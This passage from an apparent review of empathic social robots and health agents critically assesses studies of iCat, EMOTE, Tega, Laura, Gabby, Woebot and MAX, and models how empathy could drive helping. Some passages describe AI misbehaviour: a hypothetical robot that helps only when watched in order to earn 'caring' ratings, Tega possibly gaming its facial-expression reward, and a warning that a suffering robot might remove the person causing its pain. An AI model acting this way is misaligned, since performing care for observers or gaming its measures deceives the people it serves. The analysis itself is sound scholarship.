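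The researchers kept the two designs as similar as they could, but the studies had different participants, and children were not randomly assigned to an empathic or a non-empathic iCat. Besides reacting to the child's feelings, the newer robot remembered past games and gave advice and praise. Its memory alone might explain the steady ratings. In a later two-month study of 46 children aged 8 to 10, a robot that used its memory of earlier sessions to personalise conversations kept children interested for longer. *The Effects of Social Presence and Familiarity on Children–Robot Interactions* also reports stable ratings of social presence with a quite different robot, the small humanoid RoBoHon, though over only about half an hour of interaction in total.

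In the last session, Leite's team also asked whether the children felt supported by the iCat. The children rated it higher on average than 416 American children had rated their peers, and the team concluded that the robot seemed about as supportive as peers do. This comparison means little, because the American children were 13 on average and were rating real friends and classmates. The Portuguese version of the questionnaire also had poor internal consistency (0.52, compared with 0.91 for the original). Children of this age also like to please adults, and two experimenters were in the room during the games.

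According to the interviews, the children liked praise best among the robot's supportive acts, then emotional support, then advice, and they liked tangible assistance least. When the iCat sacrificed a piece to help, some of them thought it had made a mistake. One child could not understand why the robot had let him take its queen. Seven of the 16 said the strangest thing about the iCat was its joke about being lucky in love and unlucky in chess, one of only two jokes in its repertoire.

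### An empathic tutor for pairs of pupils

The European project EMOTE used the idea in lessons, where a robot worked with two pupils at once. Alves-Oliveira and colleagues (2019), in *Empathic Robot for Group Learning*, tested it with a game about sustainable energy. The two pupils and the robot, the upper half of a NAO, took turns building a city on a large touch-table, trying to balance its economy, environment and citizens' well-being.

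The robot estimated the pair's "emotional climate" from signs such as smiles and whether they were looking at the game. If they seemed bored and were taking a long time to decide, it might ask what they should do now. If they seemed engaged, it might tell them they were playing well. Some of its behaviour followed rules based on what teachers did. The rest came from a model trained on sessions in which experts controlled the robot remotely. These experts saw only the processed information that the robot would later have, much like the empathisers who trained CARE.

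Unlike the iCat study, this one had control groups. The researchers randomly assigned 63 pupils, about 14 years old on average, to play for half an hour in pairs with the empathic robot, in pairs with a less responsive version, or in threes without a robot. Every pupil took a 12-question test on energy before and after the game.

| Group | Pupils | Test score before | Test score after | Share of coded talk that was "meaningful conversation" |
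|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic robot | 22 | 9.29 | 7.90 | 25% |
| Less responsive robot | 20 | 9.20 | 8.30 | 12% |
| No robot | 21 | 9.33 | 8.38 | 18% |

Scores fell in every group, with no significant difference between the groups. The robot is unlikely to be the cause, since pupils without one also did worse. The second test may have been harder for the pupils in this study. A pilot had found the two tests equally difficult, but its participants were in grades 4 and 5 and averaged only about 5 correct answers.

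Observers coded what pupils said as comments on the score, in-depth discussion or "meaningful conversation", which required a pupil to object to something or take a position. Pupils with the empathic robot talked less about the score and had a larger share of meaningful conversations. Alves-Oliveira and colleagues take this as partial support for their hypothesis that an empathic robot improves learning.

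The reported percentages and test statistic imply 39 meaningful conversations in the 11 groups with the empathic robot (about 3.5 per group), 14 in the 10 groups with the less responsive robot (about 1.4), and 22 in the 7 groups without a robot (about 3.1). These figures suggest that the less responsive robot may have discouraged discussion as much as the empathic one encouraged it, although the groups without a robot had an extra pupil to disagree with. The statistical test treated remarks from the same group as independent, which weakens the result.

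The two robots differed in more than empathy. The less responsive one also lacked the model trained on the experts' behaviour, aimed its gaze less precisely, and didn't adjust its voice to the pupils. Any of these differences could have made it a less engaging partner.

The researchers then followed another group for two months, with a session every other week. Twenty pupils took part, all with the empathic robot, and the analysis covers 18 of them. Their average test score was 9.00 at the start, 6.89 after the first session and 7.28 after the last. Alves-Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the pupils had begun to question what they thought they knew. That is possible, but pupils who had learned nothing could have got the same scores.

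By the last session, pupils were upgrading more of their buildings and skipping more turns to let earlier decisions take effect. Most also recalled finding the robot more helpful over time. The study had no control group, so these changes could equally have come from playing the same game four times.

### Learning from a child's smile

Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab ran a two-month study with a control group throughout, reported in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (2016). Their robot, Tega, which was furry and the size of a teddy bear, joined children aged 3 to 5 at their preschool for up to seven sessions of a tablet game that taught Spanish words.

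Commercial software estimated two things from the child's face. *Valence* ran from −100 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant), and *engagement* from 0 to 100. Tega could respond in seven ways, including excitement, frustration, a yawn and doing nothing. Initially it mostly mirrored the child. In the personalised version, it then learned by trial and error which responses earned the highest reward:

reward = 0.4 × (valence + 100) / 2 + 0.6 × engagement

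If a child's valence were 20, rescaled to 60, and their engagement were 50, Tega's reward would be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 50, or 54. In the other version, Tega kept its initial rules throughout.

Of the 34 children who enrolled, 27 completed at least three sessions. The researchers then excluded nine who were still learning English and did not follow the spoken instructions, which left nine children in each condition. Between the first and last sessions, average valence rose by 7 points with the personalised robot and fell by 18 with the other. The difference between these changes was statistically significant (*p* = 0.025), although the two groups did not differ significantly in either session alone.

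This is better evidence than the iCat study that adapting to a child can counter a decline over time. But the same software provided both the reward and the outcome measure, so Tega may have become better at eliciting expressions that the software scored highly without making the children any happier. The children learned some Spanish words, mainly those that came up most often, but Gordon and colleagues don't report that the personalised robot taught more words.

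The robot also learned almost nothing about comforting children. It never detected a child in a lasting negative state, so its rules for that situation hardly changed. A robot trained only through a pleasant preschool game would be poorly prepared to help a child who is upset.

### Larger studies and newer robots

*Robots as Social Companions?*, published online in 2025, had far more participants than these trials. It surveyed 400 children aged 8 and 9 five times about a social robot. About half of the time, children who saw the robot as more of a companion in one survey felt more social presence in the next. Feeling more social presence generally did not lead children to see the robot as more of a companion later. High social presence, one of the main outcomes in the iCat study, may therefore be weak evidence that a friendship is developing.

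Large language models have removed one obvious cause of boredom, since robots no longer have to repeat the same material. There is still little long-term evidence about their effects. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 studies of robots that use such models and describes the research as largely exploratory, with widely varying methods and measures.

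### When the company closes

Companies have also sold companion robots directly to families, with no researcher to decide when the relationship ends. Moxie, a small robot with an animated face, was meant to help children aged about 5 to 10 practise social and emotional skills. It cost around $800 and depended on its maker's servers for conversation. In December 2024 its maker, the Californian company Embodied, announced it was shutting down after a funding round failed, and warned that Moxie would stop working. It gave parents a letter to help them explain this to their children. Embodied later released software that let technically minded owners keep the robot running from their own computers.

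The EMOTE researchers planned for the robot's departure by telling pupils at the start exactly how long it would stay, as a school might with a temporary teacher. A company that expects to stay in business has little reason to give such a warning, and Embodied could not have given families an end date when they bought the robot. A sudden shutdown is worse for a child who has been fond of the robot for months.

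Moxie's closure hasn't ended interest in such products. In June 2026, Knutsson's *Robot pets with AI could soon live with you* reported that Colin Angle, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum company iRobot, had unveiled an "emotionally aware" home robot called a Familiar, designed to learn a household's routines and encourage healthier habits. Two months later, Sara Harrison wrote in MIT Technology Review about companion robots for neurodivergent children. Lucas Rowlands (2026) recommended her article in *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?* on Longreads, which described the article as being about whether these toys can deliver "for the long haul".

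## Relational agents in health care

Adults also tire of a machine that repeats itself, and a health adviser can't do much good unless people are willing to keep using it for weeks or months. The computer scientist Timothy Bickmore spent years building animated characters for such long-term use. In *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, Bickmore and Picard (2005) define a *relational agent* as a program designed to build a long-term social and emotional relationship with its user. Their cautionary example was the animated assistant in Microsoft Office, which presumably did well in short tests before release but infuriated many people who encountered it repeatedly.

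Researchers designed agents to build relationships with users because psychotherapy patients who get on well with their therapist tend to do better. Psychologists call the helpful part of this relationship the *working alliance*. The Working Alliance Inventory, a 36-item questionnaire, measures the bond between patient and therapist (mutual liking and trust), their agreement on what the patient should do, and their agreement on goals. Bickmore hoped that people who formed an alliance with a program would keep using it and follow its advice. However, a user can like an agent and still stop using it, or use it every day without following its advice.

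### Conversations from a menu

FitTrack, the system that Bickmore and Picard tested, had an exercise adviser called Laura. Laura spoke aloud and gestured, while the user replied by choosing a sentence from a short list. Bickmore had let users speak to an earlier agent, REA. Even when a hidden person listened in place of software, users felt that REA wasn't paying attention, because its replies came from a fixed set. A menu avoided this problem because the writers could write a suitable reply to every option.

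The script is a network in which each reply leads to another line of dialogue. Suppose Tom, still looking for work, joins a walking programme and the agent asks how he is. This invented fragment shows how a writer might handle his answer:

| Tom's choice | The agent's response | What the program does next |
|---|---|---|
| "Great!" | Smiles: "I'm glad to hear it." | Asks about yesterday's walk |
| "Not so good." | Looks concerned: "I'm sorry to hear that." | Stores "low mood" and asks if he is tired, ill or worried |
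| "I'd rather not say." | Nods: "That's fine." | Asks about yesterday's walk |

If Tom chooses "Not so good" and then "worried", the agent might say that it hopes things get easier soon, and then ask about his walk. The next day, the agent can use his stored answer to ask whether he is still worried. Tom may find this considerate, but the program has no record of what he is worried about, because the menu has no option for job applications.

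Laura's writers also labelled lines as task-related, social, encouraging or empathetic. The software turned these labels into facial expressions, tones of voice and camera distances, so Laura could appear to move closer for a sympathetic remark. Besides expressing empathy, Laura made small talk and jokes, used the person's first name, mentioned earlier conversations, and checked how their relationship was going. Later agents disclosed things about themselves, and in one study they told human life stories as their own.

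Laura was designed to become friendlier over the first seven conversations, because the alliance between patients and human therapists levels off after about seven sessions. The menus gave users friendly things to say, such as "Hi Laura, great to see you", so the writers scripted some of the warmth on both sides.

Menus work less well when their writers don't know what people will want to say. *Maintaining Reality* (Bickmore, Puskar and colleagues, 2010) describes another version of Laura, which encouraged people with schizophrenia to take their antipsychotic medication. When users reported taking the wrong dose, Laura asked why and offered a list of reasons. Users chose "some other reason" 29 of the 41 times they answered, so their answers usually didn't explain why they had taken the wrong dose.

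If a user reported thoughts of self-harm, Laura asked them to phone the study nurse and displayed the number. The laptop had no internet connection, so the program couldn't alert anyone itself.

### Does the script create a bond?

The FitTrack experiment is the best test of this question because it included two versions of Laura, a relational one and one without the relationship-building behaviour. Bickmore and Picard randomly assigned 101 adults who wanted to exercise more to one of these versions or to no agent. Everybody received a pedometer, progress charts and educational material about walking. Those with an agent also talked to it for about ten minutes a day over a month.

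Comparing the two Lauras separates the effect of the relational behaviour from the effect of having an animated adviser. It doesn't isolate empathy, because the less friendly Laura also lacked jokes, small talk and references to earlier conversations.

Near the end of the month, users of the relational Laura rated their bond with it at 4.64 out of 7, compared with 4.33 for the other version. The two groups' ratings of agreement on tasks and goals did not differ significantly. Bickmore and Picard report the difference in bond as significant (*t* = 2.26), but an ordinary *t*-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives only about 1.2, which would not be significant. Their analysis may have adjusted for something else, such as gender, but the evidence for a stronger bond is weaker than the reported result suggests.

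The final conversation provides better evidence. Users could leave with a plain "Bye" or with "Take care Laura, I'll miss you". The sentimental farewell was chosen by 69 per cent of those with the relational Laura and 35 per cent of those with the other version. The choice had no consequences for them, but it suggests that many had grown fond of the character, or at least wanted to be polite to it.

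Bickmore, Pfeifer and Jack (2009), in *Taking the Time to Care*, made a similar comparison with a virtual nurse for patients leaving hospital. The discharge conversation typically lasts less than eight minutes, although the average patient leaves with ten medicines. At Boston Medical Center, a more thorough process had cut return visits to hospital by 30 per cent in a trial of 749 patients, but it took up to an extra hour of a nurse's time. The virtual nurse, on a touchscreen beside the bed, went through each patient's instructions, tested their understanding, and passed unresolved questions to a human nurse.

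The researchers first tried the system on 30 people pretending to be patients, then on 19 real patients. In both studies, they randomly assigned people to a version of the nurse with or without relational behaviour, so the comparison again tests all the relational behaviours together, not empathy alone. The pretend patients found the relational nurse friendlier. The real patients found its information more useful. They also rated it as more caring, but that difference fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07). Participants gave nine ratings in the first study and twelve in the second, and the clear advantage appeared on a different rating each time, so chance could explain either result.

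Of the real patients, 74 per cent said they would rather get their instructions from the virtual nurse than from a doctor or human nurse. They most often cited the time and information it gave them. One participant in the first study said the nurse must care because it kept asking if she was tired and wanted a break. Those offers were scripted, but they were also useful to somebody facing a long list of medicines.

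In an early version, if a person made any mistake in the test on their medicines, the virtual nurse explained all the medicines again, which typically took 19 minutes. Many people were visibly upset, so the designers changed the program to show them where to find the answer in their booklet. This change may have made the nurse seem more considerate than adding another sympathetic sentence would have.

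### Do people keep using the agent?

In FitTrack, 89 of the 101 participants completed the month, and the dropouts were spread evenly across the three groups. The relational behaviour therefore didn't noticeably improve retention, though the $25 paid at the end gave everyone a reason to stay. Users of the relational Laura were more eager to continue working with Laura, both at the end and two weeks later. They were not significantly more eager to continue using FitTrack as a whole.

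Most of the participants Bickmore and Picard interviewed found the conversations repetitive at some point, even though the writers had varied them from day to day. A few said this made them less motivated to exercise. One had tried hard at first, believing that every response was new, but by the end could predict some of Laura's replies. Bickmore later found that varying an agent's dialogue was enough to make people follow a health programme more closely.

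The schizophrenia study enrolled 20 people, but four withdrew before it began. The researchers had usable records for 15, who talked to Laura on an average of 66 per cent of the available days. Nine had at least 25 conversations in 31 days. One person worried that the program was passing on personal information but continued after the nurse reassured them. Another became paranoid and stopped using it.

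As precautions, the designers removed Laura's brief glances away from the user, which some patients might have found untrustworthy, and had Laura remind people that it was only a computer character. They also prepared users for the end of the month, a planned ending that families who bought a Moxie robot did not have. Laura mentioned it several days in advance and told them, "I will miss you, but I know you will do super on your own."

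People who felt closer to Laura used it more (correlation 0.64). Bickmore and colleagues take this as evidence that the alliance is important. But people who talk to a character more often have more time to become attached to it, and those who dislike it are likely to stop early. The study had no comparison group, such as users of a second version of Laura, so it can't show whether the relationship kept people using the program.

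Gabby, an agent for Black and African American women who might become pregnant, had a much longer trial. The agent covered more than a hundred health risks, from low folic acid intake to smoking, and the researchers asked women to log in at least once every two weeks for a year. Gardiner, Bickmore and colleagues (2021), in *Using Health Information Technology to Engage African American Women on Nutrition*, analysed the 480 participants who had reported a risk connected with diet or supplements. Of the 240 assigned to Gabby, 198 used it at least once. The median was six logins in the year, and those who used it spent a median total of 74 minutes talking to it. That is modest contact for a relationship, though Gardiner and colleagues point out that it is much longer than a routine annual doctor's visit.

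### Does health behaviour change?

People who used the relational Laura did not exercise more than those who used the other version. Activity rose in all three FitTrack groups during the month and fell after it ended. Two weeks later, 63 per cent of those who completed the study were no more active than at the start, and the drop was sharpest among users of the relational Laura. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, but there was no sign of one in the averages.

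After the study began, the researchers found that many participants were already active, so they also analysed the least active ones separately. In the final week, people in this group who had either version of Laura exercised for more than 30 minutes on an average of 5.7 days, compared with 3.4 days for those without an agent. If this finding is reliable, it suggests that having an adviser to report to helps people exercise, whether or not the adviser is warm.

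Later trials tested whole programs. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of an Automated Exercise Coach for Older Adults*, Bickmore, Silliman and colleagues (2013) assigned 263 inactive people, with an average age of 71, to either a virtual coach and pedometer or a pedometer alone. The first group had the coach on a tablet at home for two months, then could use it only at a kiosk in their clinic's waiting room for the next ten months.

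The main Gabby trial, published in 2020, compared the agent with a letter that listed a woman's health risks and encouraged her to discuss them with a clinician. The 528 participants had an average of 21 risks each. The researchers asked them how far they had got in addressing each risk, from not considering a change to maintaining one.

Another study of older adults compared human coaches with a virtual walking coach called Carmen (unrelated to the mother in *Carmen's Bright IDEAS*). According to Stanford Medicine's *Both virtual and human coaches help older adults walk more* (2020), the two kinds of coach had similar conversations with participants about their days and progress. Northeastern University's *The new fitness coach might not have a body* gives the changes in walking time.

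| Trial and comparison | Outcome | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| FitTrack: relational or non-relational Laura, end of month | Days a week with over 30 minutes of activity | 6.22 | 6.25 |
| Older adults: coach or pedometer only, 2 months | Steps a day | 4,041 | 3,499 |
| Older adults: coach or pedometer only, 12 months | Steps a day | 3,861 | 3,383 |
| Carmen or a human coach, end of study | Increase in weekly walking | 154 minutes | 132 minutes |
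| Gabby or a letter, 6 months | Risks on which women reported taking action | 50.0% | 42.7% |

Only the FitTrack comparison tests relational behaviour separately from the rest of the program. The other agents also set goals, gave feedback and offered practical advice, any of which could have helped. Carmen's result is encouraging for anyone who wants a cheaper alternative to human coaches, but it doesn't show that Carmen's friendliness mattered. Human coaches' empathy may add little to a walking programme in which someone checks progress every week.

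In the older adults' trial, the difference in steps was significant at two months (*p* = 0.01) but not at twelve (*p* = 0.09), which was the main outcome. The researchers say the effect waned, but the difference only fell from 542 steps to 478. The later estimate was less certain, so the trial doesn't establish whether the benefit lasted. At both points, people with good health literacy walked significantly more with the coach, but those with poor health literacy did not. This is disappointing because Bickmore had designed similar agents for people who struggle with medical information. PEDro, a database that rates physiotherapy trials, gave the trial 6 out of 10, partly because the two groups were not comparable at the start.

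Gabby's advantage over the letter was statistically strong and persisted at twelve months in the full trial. However, it is based on what women told interviewers, and many didn't take part in the later interviews. Among the women with nutrition risks, Gardiner and colleagues had complete six-month data for 116 of the 240 assigned to Gabby and 146 of the 240 who got the letter. If women who had used Gabby without changing anything were especially reluctant to answer, the results would overstate its effect. The women with missing data were similar in the two groups on characteristics such as age and income, but they may not have made similar progress.

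For nutrition alone, women with Gabby reported taking action on 53 per cent of their risks at six months, against 43 per cent with the letter. By twelve months, the difference was no longer significant. Gabby seemed to help most with changes that women were already considering. Women with Gabby made progress on 75 per cent of these, compared with 52 per cent in the letter group. The paper gives the *p*-value as 0.006 in the abstract and 0.056 in the main text, so it is unclear whether this difference was significant. Women who logged in more often also made more progress, but they may have been more determined from the start.

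*Study protocol for the implementation of the Gabby Preconception Care System* (Walter, Julce and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan to introduce Gabby at 12 community health sites to see whether it would work outside a research trial. The study would have no control group, so it was better suited to showing how well Gabby fitted into ordinary care than whether it caused women to change.

The evidence that the medication version of Laura changed behaviour is weaker still. Thirteen people reported taking 89 per cent of their prescribed doses on average, but nobody checked with urine tests or electronic pill bottles. People could join only if they had missed medication at least twice in the previous three days, and some would probably have improved after a bad spell without any help.

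Research by other teams also gives clearer evidence that conversational agents help than that empathy does. The systematic review *Promoting Physical Activity Through Conversational Agents* covers ten randomised trials. In six, people with an agent did better on some measure of physical activity than a control group, and in one they did not. In the other three, everyone had an agent, but the groups differed in features such as financial incentives, rewards, or whether the agent had an animated body. None of those three compared a sympathetic agent with an otherwise identical one without sympathy.

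### Woebot

Woebot, a friendly chatbot without an animated body, brought the scripted approach to the public. It guided people through exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. It launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave "breakthrough device" status to Woebot Health's separate treatment for postpartum depression. This status can speed up development and review, but it isn't approval.

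Woebot's company adopted Bickmore's vocabulary. The Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* calls Woebot a "relational agent" and repeats the claim that its bond with users was comparable to that between patients and human therapists. This claim is about how users felt, and given the FitTrack results, it would be rash to infer that their health improved to the same degree. Lisetti and colleagues' test of a virtual alcohol counsellor also did not establish that liking an agent leads people to change their behaviour.

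Woebot Health retired the app on 30 June 2025. In Aguilar (2025), *What happened to Woebot?*, the company's founder, Alison Darcy, blames the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. These were a problem even before the company began working out how to add generative AI. Its researchers tested that technology in an exploratory randomised trial, reported in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues).

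Woebot's users had about two months' warning and could download their conversations before the app closed. Darcy attributed the closure to regulation and money, so it is not evidence that people had stopped liking Woebot or that its scripted conversations had stopped helping them.

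## Choosing a kind reply versus being moved to help

When a user told one of Bickmore's health agents about a bad day, the agent looked concerned, said something sympathetic and moved on to the next item in its script. The program used the person's feelings mainly to choose what to say and display, which is *output selection*. An agent with *motivation* would also consider the person's welfare when choosing its goals, even if that interfered with its own task.

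Lim and Yalçin contrast feeling empathy with expressing it, which they observe is the focus of both the older agents and today's language models. But motivation is different from feeling, because a program could give weight to Tom's welfare without feeling anything, and a program that somehow felt sad about Tom might still do nothing for him.

### The weight on someone else's welfare

Suppose a household robot is vacuuming when Tom, who has an interview in an hour, finds that his only shirt is creased. The robot could stop and iron it. On an arbitrary scale, the interruption costs the robot 3 and the ironed shirt gives Tom 5. If *w* is the weight the robot puts on Tom's welfare, then

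value of helping = 5*w* − 3

and the value of carrying on vacuuming is 0. With *w* = 0, helping is worth −3, so the robot says it is sorry about the shirt and does nothing. With *w* = 0.7, helping is worth 0.5, so it irons. The break-even weight is 0.6. Since the apology costs nothing, both robots can offer it, and Tom learns nothing about *w* from hearing it.

Paiva, Correia and colleagues (2021) use the same two quantities in *Empathy and Prosociality in Social Agents*, where they describe prosocial behaviour as accepting a cost to give someone else a gain. They point out that most designs for "rational" agents assume pure self-interest, which amounts to setting *w* to 0. But a meta-analysis found that people cooperated 47.4 per cent of the time on average in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other.

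The same chapter cites the view that empathy makes people more generous by raising the weight they put on another's outcomes. A designer could copy this by using an agent's computed degree of empathy as the weight *w*. In the invented example with EMMA and the insulted MAX, that degree was 0.29 after a compliment and 0.56 without one. Both are below 0.6, so EMMA would not have ironed the shirt in either case.

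Connecting empathy to action in this way would also make its faults more serious. The psychologist Paul Bloom, whom the chapter quotes, argues that "empathy is biased" and can encourage racism. If EMMA frowns less for a character it likes less, it does little harm, but a robot with the same bias would leave some people without help. Misreading people would matter more too. If Tom is relieved to have an excuse to miss the interview, a robot that only selects output makes an unsuitable remark, while the one with *w* = 0.7 abandons its work to do something he doesn't want.

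### A test for an architecture

Two questions help distinguish an agent that is moved to help from one that only selects a kind reply. Does someone else's state affect how the agent values actions other than messages? Would the agent give something up to help that person when nobody is watching?

The second question matters because helping can itself be a display. A robot with *w* = 0 that earns 4 points whenever somebody rates it as caring will iron in front of Tom, because doing so is worth 4 − 3 = 1. If he is out and will never know who did it, ironing is worth −3, so the robot doesn't iron. While Tom is watching, this robot can't be told apart from the one that gives his welfare a weight of 0.7.

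A developer could test in simulation whether empathy changes an agent's actions by disconnecting its face and voice and comparing its empathic and non-empathic versions. If both versions then do the same things, the empathy affected only what the agent expressed. The developer could also vary how much the robot gives up and how much the person benefits. A rule such as "iron when Tom looks sad" makes the robot act, but the robot would give up 3 units to give Tom 0.1, and would ignore a large benefit to him if he looked cheerful. A robot that weighed his welfare would respond to the size of the benefit.

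The table applies the two questions to the agents that respond to someone else's feelings.

| Agent | What the other's state changes | Actions other than messages? | Cost borne unseen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | Face, voice, blinking, breathing, set sentences | No | No |
| EDAMS | Facial expression | No | No |
| CARE's companion characters | When to respond, and with what emotion or kind of reply | No | No |
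| MAX playing Skip-Bo | Facial expression; it plays to win regardless | No | No |
| Laura | Sentences, expressions and the next topic | No | No |
| Tega | Which of seven responses it gives | No | No |
| iCat | Face, remarks and sometimes a deliberately bad chess move | Yes | Worsens its own position, but by rule |
| MAX building a tower | Face, and where and how fast it puts down a block | Yes | Extra effort, but for a shared goal |
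| Rodrigues's characters | An emotion that triggers an action | Possibly | Untested |

Tega is hard to classify because its reward depended entirely on the child's state, so in a sense the robot did pursue something about the child. But software estimated that state from the child's face, and Tega could raise the reward only by choosing a different expressive display. It had no other task, so the trial could not show what it would have given up for the child.

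The iCat comes closer, since losing a piece on purpose weakens its position. *e-GenIA3* (Taverner, Vivancos and Botti, 2022) likewise describes it as taking the child's emotions into account when choosing its next move. However, neither its mood threshold nor what it learned about cheering up each child involved weighing the benefit to the child against the damage to that position.

Children liked these sacrifices least of the iCat's kinds of support, which suggests why designers had little reason to go further. Users easily notice a sympathetic remark, but help that an agent doesn't announce may not raise its score on a questionnaire about perceived empathy.

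Paiva and colleagues' 2017 survey listed the ability to act on another's behalf among the requirements for an empathic agent. Yet its summary table of 14 systems, nine virtual agents and five robots, has a column for how each expresses empathy, such as through faces, voices, words and movements, and none for what it does to help. Even the system that includes MAX's tower-building appears there only as "multimodal emotional expression". Paiva and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had done little to explore actions that might reduce a partner's distress. The 2021 chapter still reported little work that built the link between empathy and helping into an agent's architecture.

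### MAX and the tower

*Sharing Emotions and Space*, by Boukricha, Nguyen and Wachsmuth, describes the clearest exception. MAX and a human partner face each other across a table in virtual reality and take turns adding blocks to a tower. The blocks are numbered, and stacking them in order makes the tallest tower. Some of the blocks a player needs may be hard to reach.

MAX first estimates how the partner feels from the effort needed to reach a block. It gives a block within easy reach a value from 0 to 100, with higher values for closer blocks. A block that requires leaning forward gets a value between −100 and 0, and one out of reach gets −100. To apply this to the partner, MAX assumes that the partner's reach is the same as its own. This is self-projection again, but it is safer here because reach varies less than goals do.

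If the partner's estimated pleasure becomes negative, MAX moves the most suitable block towards them. The degree of empathy determines how far:

new position = old position + degree of empathy × (closest possible position − old position)

The closest possible position is the point nearest the partner that MAX can reach by leaning forward. If that point is 40 centimetres from the block, MAX moves the block 10 centimetres at a degree of empathy of 0.25 and the full 40 centimetres at a degree of 1. MAX also moves faster when the degree is higher. The 2017 survey cites research from 1977 that found a similar link in people between an observer's degree of empathy and how quickly they help.

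MAX would still behave this way with its face and voice disconnected, so the computed empathy changes an action. MAX also makes more effort for a partner with whom it empathises more. Leaning forward counts as unpleasant on the program's own scale.

But the program never weighs that unpleasantness against the benefit to the partner. The degree of empathy directly sets the distance, and the distance determines the effort. Helping also doesn't conflict with MAX's task, because both players want a tall tower and a partner who can't reach a block delays them both. A purely self-interested MAX that wanted the tower built would also have a reason to pass the block.

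MAX is also most generous when its partner has been helpful and MAX itself is well supplied. Its liking for the partner starts at zero and rises as the partner places blocks conveniently for it. A second factor, deservingness, rises with the share of suitable blocks that MAX can easily reach. A partner who needed help but could offer none would therefore get less.

Boukricha and colleagues reported no trial with users, but they planned an evaluation to measure how MAX's help affected its partner's engagement. They also proposed a city-planning game in which the players would share some goals and disagree on others. That would have been a much better test, because MAX might have had to choose between a building it preferred and one its partner wanted.

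### Emotions that trigger actions or change priorities

In Rodrigues's model, the empathic emotion passes to a response component and triggers what Boukricha and colleagues call a "situation-appropriate action". That action could be practical help if a designer had included it. But the trigger works like the iCat's threshold, and doesn't by itself involve weighing the action's benefits against its drawbacks. Rodrigues and colleagues tested the model with 77 people and found that it changed how they perceived and described the characters' interactions. This is evidence that the characters seemed more empathic to an audience, but it doesn't show that any of them would make a sacrifice.

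The model that Taverner and colleagues proposed in 2022 connects emotion to action more generally. It extends AgentSpeak, a programming language for agents that have beliefs, goals and plans. One agent's emotion can produce an empathic emotion in another, whose emotional state then influences which plan it selects. In the underlying architecture, emotions can also change the priority of goals.

This lets empathy affect behaviour, but doesn't determine how. Sadness about Tom could raise the priority of ironing his shirt or of vacuuming a different room. In FearNot!, emotions already changed characters' plans, and John's fear made him look after himself. To motivate the agent to help, its designer would have to connect the emotion to a goal about Tom.

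### When the right words are the help

A defender of these agents could reply that the test sets the wrong standard for a tutor or counsellor. A lonely patient may need somebody to talk to, and a frustrated pupil may need encouragement. In both cases the agent's job is to help by talking, so it shouldn't be expected to do something else.

An agent with a well-written script can help people even if only the script's writers care about them. The virtual nurse's designers, for example, shortened its long explanations after noticing that they upset people. An agent with a narrow task and careful supervision may not need any motivation of its own.

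Kind words do not always help. Some Crystal Island players would apparently have preferred a hint to sympathy. In Klein's experiment, a sympathetic questionnaire led people to spend longer on a deliberately boring game. A program that chose sentences to keep people playing could have chosen the same ones as a program that cared how they spent their time. Their choices would differ only when the best advice was to stop playing.

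A kind reply is not always enough. Laura, for example, lacked the equipment to alert anyone if a user reported thoughts of self-harm. A better-connected program with a simple emergency rule could have done so, but such a rule covers only the emergencies its writers foresee, so motivation to help would matter most in the cases they missed.

### How far empathy moves people to help

Hoffman thought that empathy motivates caring and justice, and designers often cited this to explain why machines should have empathy. But an observer who feels personal distress at someone's suffering may leave instead of helping.

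Even someone who stays and helps may do so to end their own discomfort. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, call a motive altruistic only if its ultimate goal is to benefit the other person. Ironing someone's shirt to stop them complaining would not qualify, even though the shirt gets ironed either way.

Batson and colleagues looked for a situation in which people who want to relieve their own distress would behave differently from people who care about the person suffering. In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), 44 female students watched another student apparently receive electric shocks, and could offer to take the remaining shocks themselves. The researchers varied how much empathy the students felt and how easily they could stop watching without helping. Leaving relieves an observer's distress but does nothing for the victim, so people who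 care about the victim should still help when they are free to go.

Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes a similar experiment from 1983. When people could leave, those who mainly felt empathy were more willing to take shocks than those who mainly felt distress. When they had to watch every shock, the distressed people were more likely to help. Batson and colleagues concluded that the distressed people helped to avoid seeing more suffering.

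The robot with *w* = 0 can reproduce this pattern. Suppose its penalties are 4 for watching Tom struggle, 3 for ironing, and 1 for going to another room. It will leave. If someone locks the door, it will iron, because 3 is less than 4. The robot with *w* = 0.7 irons whether the door is open or not. Researchers who gave an agent no way to leave could therefore mistake distress for concern.

These experiments rule out escape from distress as a motive better than they rule out other selfish motives. The researchers learned what each participant had decided, so some participants may have helped because they wanted to look kind. The 2021 chapter mentions another theory, that people help to improve their own mood. Even so, Batson's wider research supports empathic concern as a motive.

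Lim and Yalçin warn that a robot that could really suffer would have a reason to get rid of whatever caused its pain. That might include the person who had come to it for sympathy.

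## Robots that develop empathy through a body and a caregiver

Most empathic agents had nothing like pain that they could try to escape. Developmental roboticists wanted to start by giving a robot simple internal states and a human caregiver.

### Asada's objection to programmed empathy

Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University, thought that designers who specify a robot's empathic behaviour limit it to the situations they have in mind. *Towards Artificial Empathy* (Asada, 2014) gives two robots from Waseda University as examples. WAMOEBA's emotional expressions depended on simulated hormones and on the robot's efforts to preserve itself, while WE-4RII had a very wide range of facial expressions and gestures. Asada admired the engineering but couldn't see how either robot would come to share a person's emotions, since its designers had specified almost everything it did.

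*Why Not Artificial Sympathy?* (Asada, Nagai and Ishihara, 2012) had already compared such robots to early AI programs made of if-then rules. It proposed specifying as little as possible and letting the robot learn the rest. Asada calls this approach *affective developmental robotics*. The robot needs a body, which connects what it perceives with what it can do, and a caregiver, who adjusts to its abilities. Asada also wanted to learn about children by building a model of their development, comparing it with real infants and revising it.

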